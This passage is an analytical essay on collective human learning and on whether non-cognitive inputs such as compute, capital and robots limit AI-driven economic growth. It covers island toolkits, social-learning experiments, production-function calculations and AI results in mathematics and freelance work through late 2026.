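Islands are a good place to test the theory because the sea limits contact, which makes it easier to tell who could learn from whom. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16.

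Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, a population ten times as large had a little under twice as many kinds of tool, and the pattern remains without Hawaii. There are large exceptions, such as Yap, which had 43 kinds for fewer than 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands, which had 19 for about 8,000.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of parts. The risk of running out of food did not explain the pattern.

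Among hunter-gatherers the results are different. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Only two supported population size, and both were of food producers. Several of the others found that people had more complex tools where their food supply was riskier. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) also concludes that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

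Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies used the census population of each local group, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information. One data set treats nine groups of Shoshone, in western North America, as separate cultures, although they intermarried and held rituals together. Neighbouring peoples in California traded over long distances with shell money. Small groups with such ties need not have fewer kinds of tools, just as small American cities do not lack drills.

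This is a good reason to discount the negative studies, but hunter-gatherer toolkits can't confirm or refute the theory until somebody measures how much contact the groups had. The positive studies have weaknesses too. Better fishing gear feeds more people, so good tools may be part of the reason a population is large. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies have more specialists, who get better through practice. Specialisation would still make human capability a group achievement, but for a different reason from the one in Henrich's model.

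### Experiments with larger and smaller groups

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who can see whose work. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues at Montpellier had 366 male students play a computer game. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then had 15 rounds to earn points with either. They worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could learn from the other members.

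The larger groups kept the complex technique, the net, more often. By the end, nobody was using it in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse than expected for their size.

*Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a single player had an 80 percent chance of using only the arrowhead. If players acted independently, all 16 members of a large group would abandon the net about 3 percent of the time (0.8^16), compared with 64 percent for a pair. The observed results were close to these predictions, so large groups kept the net mostly because they had more members who might use it. Individual players did somewhat better in larger groups, but the difference could have been chance. Derex replies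 that group size should work this way, and Henrich's model does rely on large populations having better top performers. But the experiment is only weak evidence that belonging to a large group makes each member more skilled.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, found clearer effects on individuals. They arranged participants in ten successive generations and let each person learn an image-editing task from either one or five members of the previous generation. Skill improved over the generations with five teachers but not with one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie knots expertly, and skill then declined faster with one teacher than with five. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had five teachers did better than everyone who had one. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration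 of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found similarly that participants placed more jigsaw pieces over time if they could see three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not if they saw only one.

Having more people to learn from does not always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people tried to make paper planes fly further. Distances improved over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. The improvement with one predecessor was about the same as among people who practised alone. People who saw more planes may have had too much to remember and so copied less well, which would mean that the limits of individual brains can restrict what a group learns collectively.

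Teaching can ease those limits. In another experiment with knots, described in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, live instruction helped people learn the most complex knots but made no clear difference for simpler ones.

### Children, other apes and bumblebees

All these participants had human brains. To find out whether groups of other animals would do as well, Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children. The box had three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Participants had to slide a door, then press a button so the door would slide further, then turn a dial so it would slide further still.

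After 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children solved the whole box. They explained the steps to one another, copied one another's actions and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. Dean's team saw almost none of this among the chimpanzees and capuchins. The children had the advantage of already knowing about buttons and dials, but group size still doesn't easily explain the contrast, since the animals lived in groups too. The result fits the earlier test battery, in which children did much better than apes at social learning.

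Some animals can nevertheless learn from others what they apparently do not invent themselves. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None solved it in three months. The team then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to demonstrate the solution, and 14 others learned it over the next three months.

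Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar with bumblebees in the same year. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator did not open the box in up to 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Five of the 15 bees that then spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps.

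These experiments undermine the idea that only humans can learn what they could not work out alone. They are less relevant to whether animals accumulate knowledge, because people devised both techniques and no animal improved on them. Chimpanzees occasionally add to one another's discoveries. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a new way of using a tool that arose when several animals' exploratory actions happened to combine. It appeared in only one of three comparison groups, in a study of something else.

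In a 2024 paper, the biologists Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that animal traditions can also accumulate, but only up to a point, whereas human culture is open-ended. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes some of her colony's fungus with her when she founds a new colony, so each colony inherits a crop that generations of ants have tended. Morgan and Feldman suggest that people can keep adding to what they inherit because they can imagine long sequences of steps with many smaller goals. If they are right, the most distinctive feature of human culture, its open-endedness, depends on an ability of individual minds.

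### What networks leave to individual ability

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used a game to separate the contribution of reasoning from that of social learning. Players combine basic materials into tools, then use those tools to make better ones and finally a totem pole. Some people played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see how the rest of their group had made things. Simple computer programs, or bots, played the same game but tried combinations at random. The table gives the average scores.

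| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| Humans | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing information roughly doubled the bots' score but multiplied the humans' score by eight. Human reasoning raised scores by a factor of 3.5 for players working alone and 15 for players in groups. If the benefits of reasoning and sharing had simply multiplied, humans in groups would have scored about 350, a quarter of their actual score. Reasoning and social learning therefore strongly complement each other in this game.

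The average score fell to 654 when players could see what others had made but not how they had made it. The comparison with lone players is a little unfair, since six people can try about six times as many combinations as one person in the same time. The bots chose at random, so the gap between them and humans is much wider than the gap between two people, or even between a person and a chimpanzee.

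Henrich told National Geographic that for producing complex tools, "it's better to be social than smart". He argues for this in his book *The Secret of Our Success* by imagining two populations, "geniuses" and "butterflies". A genius has a 10 percent chance of making an invention in a lifetime but only one friend to learn from. A butterfly has a 0.1 percent chance and ten friends. Members of both populations have a 50 percent chance of learning the invention from any friend who has it. In the long run, 18 percent of the geniuses have the invention, compared with 99.9 percent of the butterflies.

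The butterflies win because they are both sociable and good at learning. If the chance of learning from a friend falls from 50 to 5 percent, only 0.2 percent of butterflies end up with the invention, compared with about 10 percent of geniuses. If the chance is 20 percent, 84 percent of butterflies end up with it. Learning from others is a cognitive ability, so the example shows that being social beats being inventive but doesn't show that it beats being smart. The example also covers only how widely people share one invention, not how difficult an invention they could make.

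Henrich's model of skill also assumes that cognitive abilities are equal everywhere, which is reasonable for comparing human societies but not for comparing humans with apes. Reducing α/β from 8 to 7 helps a skill survive as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. A species that copied slightly more accurately could therefore keep a skill with far fewer members. Better copying could also explain why a modest difference between human and chimpanzee minds led to such a large difference in power.

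Larger brains and culture may also have driven each other. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues propose that accumulated knowledge favours brains that are better at learning and storing it, and that those brains allow more knowledge to accumulate. Their simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggest that this process starts only when individuals copy each other very accurately. Copying has to be more than about 85 percent accurate when social learning is already common, and nearly perfect when most individuals learn alone. Such a threshold would help explain why only one species has gone through this process, although the exact figures depend on assumptions chosen to make social learning difficult.

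The collective brain therefore explains the growth of human power since the last ice age much better than it explains the original difference between humans and chimpanzees. People today have brains no larger than those of ice-age hunters, but the population is vastly larger, and people exchange ideas across the world and inherit the results of thousands of years of work. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, the economist Brad DeLong even calls this "anthology intelligence" a superintelligence that already exists. But chimpanzees have also lived in groups and learned from one another for millions of years without building up anything comparable, most likely because individual chimpanzees are worse than humans at copying, teaching and planning.

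A machine that outperformed any single person would therefore still have to match what billions of people know and do together. It could learn much of what they have written down, though, and groups of AI agents could share discoveries. The butterflies also show that further gains in ability may help less. Raising their chance of learning from a friend from 5 to 20 percent increases the share who have the invention about 400-fold, but raising it from 50 to 100 percent adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone already has the invention. In the totem game, by contrast, there was always something further to invent, and better reasoning helped the most knowledgeable players most.

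## Calculating how far better thinking can raise output when other inputs lag

Vinding's thought experiment, in which everyone wakes up with an IQ of 200 but the same machines as before, suggests that people's power would grow far less than their ability. "Far less" could mean that output rises by half or 50-fold. Economists have a formula that relates the rise in output to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

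Even simple products need many inputs. Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil* points out that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Loggers cut the cedar, miners dig the graphite, and others make the lacquer and brass. All of them use saws, ships and power stations made by still more people. Read wanted to show that markets can coordinate these people with nobody in charge. Vinding uses the pencil to argue that growth depends on improving many tools at once. An AI system could in principle know every step, but it would still need physical inputs such as graphite.

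### Two models of growth

In 2022 Vinding described two models of growth at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the single-bottleneck model, the thinking ability of individual humans is by far the main limit on technology and the economy. Once AI systems surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, the economy could double every few months or even weeks. In the many-bottlenecks model, thinking is one limit among several, alongside energy, factories and scientific instruments, so growth continues at roughly its recent pace even if AI systems surpass people at every kind of thinking. Vinding associates the single-bottleneck model with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others. He finds the many-bottlenecks model more plausible and gives less than a 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

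Vinding's main evidence is that the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s but only about 3 percent a year in the 2010s, while computers surpassed people at more and more tasks. If thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have sped up. One critic answered that population growth had slowed, so the number of people who could have new ideas also rose more slowly. Vinding agrees that population matters but says innovations per person have fallen too.

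In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones similarly notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. This is weaker evidence against the single-bottleneck model than it looks, because thinking consists of many tasks that may be complements. A physicist with a fast computer still has to decide what to calculate. If choosing the question is the scarce part of thinking, superhuman arithmetic leaves thinking as a whole almost as scarce as before. We can therefore infer little from past computers about machines that can do every part of thinking.

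### The production function

The constant-elasticity production function gives the output Y that results from two inputs, here thinking (T) and everything else (X):

Y = [a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution is σ. The weight a shows how much thinking counts, and if both inputs start at 1, it equals thinking's initial share of income. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = T^a × X^(1−a).

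Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, so a is 0.5, and thinking then rises 1,000-fold while everything else stays fixed.

- At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or about 2.
- At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
- At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √1,000 + 0.5)², or about 266.

The table gives the factor by which output rises for other values.

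| Elasticity | Thinking rises 10-fold | Thinking rises 1,000-fold | Thinking rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity σ is below 1, more thinking cannot raise output past a ceiling of [1/(1 − a)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), which rises very steeply as σ approaches 1. Showing that thinking and other inputs are complements is therefore not enough to establish how low the ceiling is. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 512-fold at 0.9, although the inputs are complements in both cases.

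The ceiling also depends on the weight given to thinking. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the ceiling to 10-fold. The single-bottleneck model could therefore be right either because thinking easily replaces other inputs or because thinking already accounts for most of what limits output.

The formula also requires a quantity of thinking, and nobody knows whether raising everyone's IQ to 200 would amount to twice as much thinking or 1,000 times as much. And it treats better thinking as equivalent to more of the same thinking, even though a thousand average mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician finds in a year.

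### Chains with weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although thousands of other parts worked. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal. In his O-ring model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's expected value depends on the chance that all of them succeed.

A product that depends on ten complementary tasks, each with a 90 percent chance of success, succeeds only when all ten do, which is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of the time. If a machine does nine of the tasks perfectly, the success rate rises to 90 percent and output rises 2.6-fold. Any further gain has to come from the human doing the tenth task. Improving that person's work is now also worth 2.6 times as much as before, because the other nine tasks no longer fail.

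Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019. When machines take over a task and keep improving, its output becomes plentiful and cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with farming in rich countries. A growing share of spending then goes to tasks that have hardly improved, and these determine how fast the economy grows. Vinding had already quoted their conclusion in 2018, that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

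In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. Workers earn about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so its weight is one third. With an elasticity of 0.3, they find that output would rise by 18 percent (their formula gives 19). If machines had infinite productivity only in the tasks that software does now, which account for about 2 percent of the economy, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

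The cognitive figure depends heavily on the elasticity. Output would rise by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. The figure also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the existing workers, manual labour would double, and output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. That would be a very large one-time gain, but nothing in the calculation would lead to explosive growth.

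Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because people used them for more and more tasks. This supports the many-bottlenecks view of history, but the 87 percent figure depends heavily on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to an impossible 134 percent at 0.5. The estimates of how many tasks machines had taken over came from ChatGPT.

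For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulated two scenarios in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research.

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend by 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

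Infinite income is not a realistic prediction, but the model does show that weak links restrain growth only until machines can take over the last of them. Automating the last few percent of tasks therefore matters more than automating all the rest. If machines could do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity but never do the other 5 percent, output would rise by a factor of 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

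### What is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines and buildings. The average in one review of many such studies is 0.3, while recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to a shortage of workers by giving some of the workers' tasks to machines.

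They also find support in business spending on computing. Since the 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing easily replaced other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it became cheaper that its share would have risen. The falling share is good evidence that computers and other inputs were complements over that period. But most of those computers could not do the work of a lawyer or an engineer, so the same may not hold for machines that can.

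None of these figures measures how easily thinking can replace other inputs. Workers in a factory study contribute physical labor as well as thinking. An AI system that designs a better machine also does something different from an extra worker who operates the old one.

Another difficulty is that ordinary data contain only small changes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, notes that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold. In the example with equal weights, doubling the amount of thinking raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 percent at 2. A study could easily miss this difference, but when thinking rises 1,000-fold, output roughly doubles at the lower elasticity and rises 266-fold at the higher one. Nobody has tested whether a single elasticity holds over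 such a range.

The elasticity also tends to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites Charles Jones's 2003 suggestion that firms at first have no good use for an input that becomes plentiful, but over time invent ways of working that rely on it more. A restaurant with twice as many cooks and the same stove will serve few extra meals tonight, but next year it could offer more cold dishes. If plentiful thinking speeds up such inventions, short-run estimates will understate how much it can raise output.

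### Does computing power limit AI research?

The dispute matters most for research on AI itself. If AI systems can improve their own software, each improvement could speed up the next. But researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments use a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when software would improve explosively without more chips. In its model, the quality of algorithms (A) improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant and F is research effort, which combines compute and thinking through the same production function as before. The exponent φ is above 1 if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier and below 1 if it makes the next one harder. The exponent λ is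 at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time.

If the elasticity is above 1, explosive improvement requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu think possible. If it is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so φ alone must exceed 1. With a φ that high, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

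One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking, based on spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the four firms bought much more of it per employee, as expected of firms that can easily replace staff with compute.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of AI models. Researchers may learn little from experiments far smaller than the models they want to improve, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments near full size. These became more expensive over time, although compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for hot dogs and buns.

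Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of the compute each firm used to train its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it fixes the number of full-size experiments at the same level for every firm in every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the second estimate mainly reflects how staff numbers changed with prices. It is therefore weak evidence that experiments limit progress, although the concern behind it is reasonable.

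Davidson had published his case a few months earlier in answer to the research group Epoch AI, which had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that self-improvement would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson calculates that with this elasticity and equal weights, AI software could progress at most about six times as fast as today, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which implies a limit of at least 32-fold.

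This argument partly assumes what it should prove, since a sceptic can accept a low limit, as Davidson acknowledges. His point about experiments is stronger. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same ability on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. Davidson also addresses the objection that only experiments near full size count. Over the previous ten years, the largest models grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not. The lack of a slowdown is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero.

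Davidson still expects compute to become a bottleneck eventually. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone will improve AI as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

Other limits apply even if compute is plentiful. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* observes that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, which is unlikely to hold for millions of AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and of human labour for any work that AI cannot do. Some models leave such limits out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI thinking replaces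 human thinking and explicitly excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments.

### Building more of what is scarce

All the ceilings in the table hold the other inputs fixed. That is realistic at the start of Vinding's thought experiment, but over the following years people with more ability would start building whatever they lacked. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which automation lets capital replicate itself, with machines making more machines. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes the same process for computing, where AI designs better chips, then AI and robots build more of them.

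At the starting values in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, society invests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Suppose that unlimited thinking doubles output, as it does at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, and that machines supply every other input. Capital is then worth 1.25 years of output, so it grows by 0.20/1.25 − 0.05, or 11 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate. If society invested half of its output, growth would reach 35 percent a year.

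So a low elasticity limits the immediate jump in output but does not necessarily keep growth slow afterwards. Later growth depends on whether machines can make more of every scarce input. If they cannot produce one essential input, such as land or a kind of manual work that robots cannot do, output will approach a new ceiling.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, against Jones and Tonetti, that the elasticity will matter little once human labour is no longer the weak link. The blogger thinks growth will then depend mainly on when general-purpose robots arrive, expects them around the end of this decade, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The forecast extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. The post gives examples of dexterous robots but does not show that factories can produce enough of them.

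In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would have strong incentives to work on whichever task was holding everything else back. The model also cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than other technologies. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

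In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model separate kinds of research that advance one another. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if machines took over new tasks fast enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and Vinding and Jones doubt that machines will take over the hard tasks quickly.

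Vinding replies in *When Machines Improve Machines* with the engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design faster ones, yet whose growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding expects that a million times as many software developers would very soon run short of hardware and energy. Relieving those shortages would mean expanding the whole economy, which nearly everyone is already trying to do.

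The comparison with Intel has a weakness, because Intel's computers never replaced the engineers, builders and truck drivers it depended on. A machine that could do all their work would remove a limit Intel always faced. Vinding also notes that the number of industrial robots has been growing by only about 12 percent a year. But a technology's growth while it is worse than its rival is a poor guide to its growth once it is better. Car sales, for example, were modest until cars became cheaper and more useful than horses.

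Vinding's argument about time is stronger. Builders need years to complete a chip factory or a power station, and much of that time goes on pouring concrete, making specialised equipment and obtaining permits. Better planning can shorten some of these steps but cannot reduce them to the weeks in which software can change. Complementarity is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between a leap in AI ability and a leap in output. Whether the delay lasts years or generations depends mostly on robots, construction and energy.

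### Forecasts and the record to late 2026

In 2023 Vinding added a forecast to his comparison of the two models. He expected AI progress to slow within a few years for three reasons. The cost of training was rising so fast that, by one projection, the trend since 2012 could not continue beyond 2026. Computer memory was improving much more slowly than AI models were growing. Developers were also likely to run out of high-quality text to train on, perhaps before 2026.

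Progress in AI ability did not slow down. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI system completed 2.5 percent of the index's paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent on the same index. Vinding was not alone in expecting too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results and concluded that almost everyone had expected less progress than occurred.

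This failure counts against Vinding's judgement of the bottlenecks inside AI research, and is moderate evidence that the inputs to that research replace one another more easily than he thought. He may have been right that training text would become scarce, but developers evidently found ways to make progress anyway, as he had said they might. The failure does not refute the many-bottlenecks model, which predicts ordinary economic growth even when AI surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Because AI has progressed fast, the state of the economy is a better test of that model than it would have been if progress had been slow.

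Vinding gave less than a 10 percent chance that American or world output would more than double by 2027, and nothing suggests that either will. This favours the many-bottlenecks model only very slightly, because the single-bottleneck model predicts explosive growth after AI has surpassed people at nearly all kinds of thinking. Vinding's sketch of the single-bottleneck model places that milestone around 2040.

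Vinding expected world economic growth to keep declining gradually, but recent American growth looks faster than he expected. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) that business investment in AI was one reason the government had revised its estimate upwards. This figure counts a little against him, but it covers only one quarter in one country. Building a data centre also adds to measured output before any AI runs in it.

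Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is making other inputs more effective. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is close to the 2.0 percent at the start of Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario and about half the 4.2 percent of their faster one. The figure is only weak evidence for the many-bottlenecks model, because firms usually need years to reorganise their work around a new technology and the most capable AI systems are only months old.

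Capital spending fits both models. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 total up to $740 billion for 2026. Firms are spending this much because machine thinking is about to become extremely valuable, according to the single-bottleneck model, or because chips, buildings and electricity limit what AI can do, according to the many-bottlenecks model. The spending shows that the other inputs are growing quickly, as critics of the fixed-input calculation expect, but human builders and factory workers still supply much of the labour.

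Even accurate figures for 2026 could not settle the matter. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise describes Charles Jones as expecting only modest effects in the medium term, however fast AI improves. The faster scenario is easier to test, because in it growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030. If productivity growth stayed near 2 percent for several years, and AI systems were by then doing most office work, that would be much stronger evidence for the many-bottlenecks model than anything available now.

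## Comparing AI results where thinking is enough with results where other inputs are needed

Individual tasks test the reply to the argument from intelligence faster than economic output does, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. If thinking and other inputs are complements, a rise in cognitive ability alone should improve performance most on tasks that need little else. By December 2026 AI had settled famous problems in mathematics, while robots under AI control still failed at most of the hardest physical tasks. This gap fits the prediction, but it has other explanations, and performance on some tasks that seem to need better equipment has improved quickly without it.

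### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

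Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a weaker one.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. When an object spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal version of Claude found a transformation that does not, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026)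 describes an outside rebuild of the proof that passed three independent checkers.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, was also solved in autumn 2026. OpenAI released a solution in September, and in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one, Williams reports.

Even these results needed more than thinking. Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he also directed the search, which began in an easier area of mathematics and then moved to another that seemed to offer a way of combining two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In mathematics, people had already built most of the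 other inputs and put them online in a form that software can use, so AI did not have to make them.

A great intellectual result may also bring little practical power. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had proved theorems by assuming it. The proof makes those theorems certain, but it does not by itself make any machine faster or stronger. Even a proof that computers can do some task faster can make little difference. If it lowered the time needed to process n items from n^2 to n^1.999, it would save about 1.4 percent of the time for a million items, since 1,000,000^0.001 is about 1.014.

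### Freelance projects and visual perception

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real projects from fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. Three people decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the professional's.

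The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent in November 2026. In between, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The index leaves out most inputs other than thinking, so its rise within a year does not show that AI overcame a shortage of them. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires physical labour, contact with a client or teamwork. Every project starts and ends with computer files, so a lack of hands, energy or legal standing cannot explain the low scores of 2025. Nearly half of the early submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 18 percent included corrupted files. Many agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game. Most of these are failures of thinking, so the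 rapid improvement is little evidence of how fast a shortage of robots or power stations could end.

The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticise each draft, so the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects both better models and better equipment. The choice of model clearly matters, because three models with similar tools scored between 6.3 and 15.8 percent, although the best one also had three times the budget.

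Better visual perception could explain much of the rise, since the early agents had trouble checking images. But judging by the percentages below, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it does not explain all of the latest gains.

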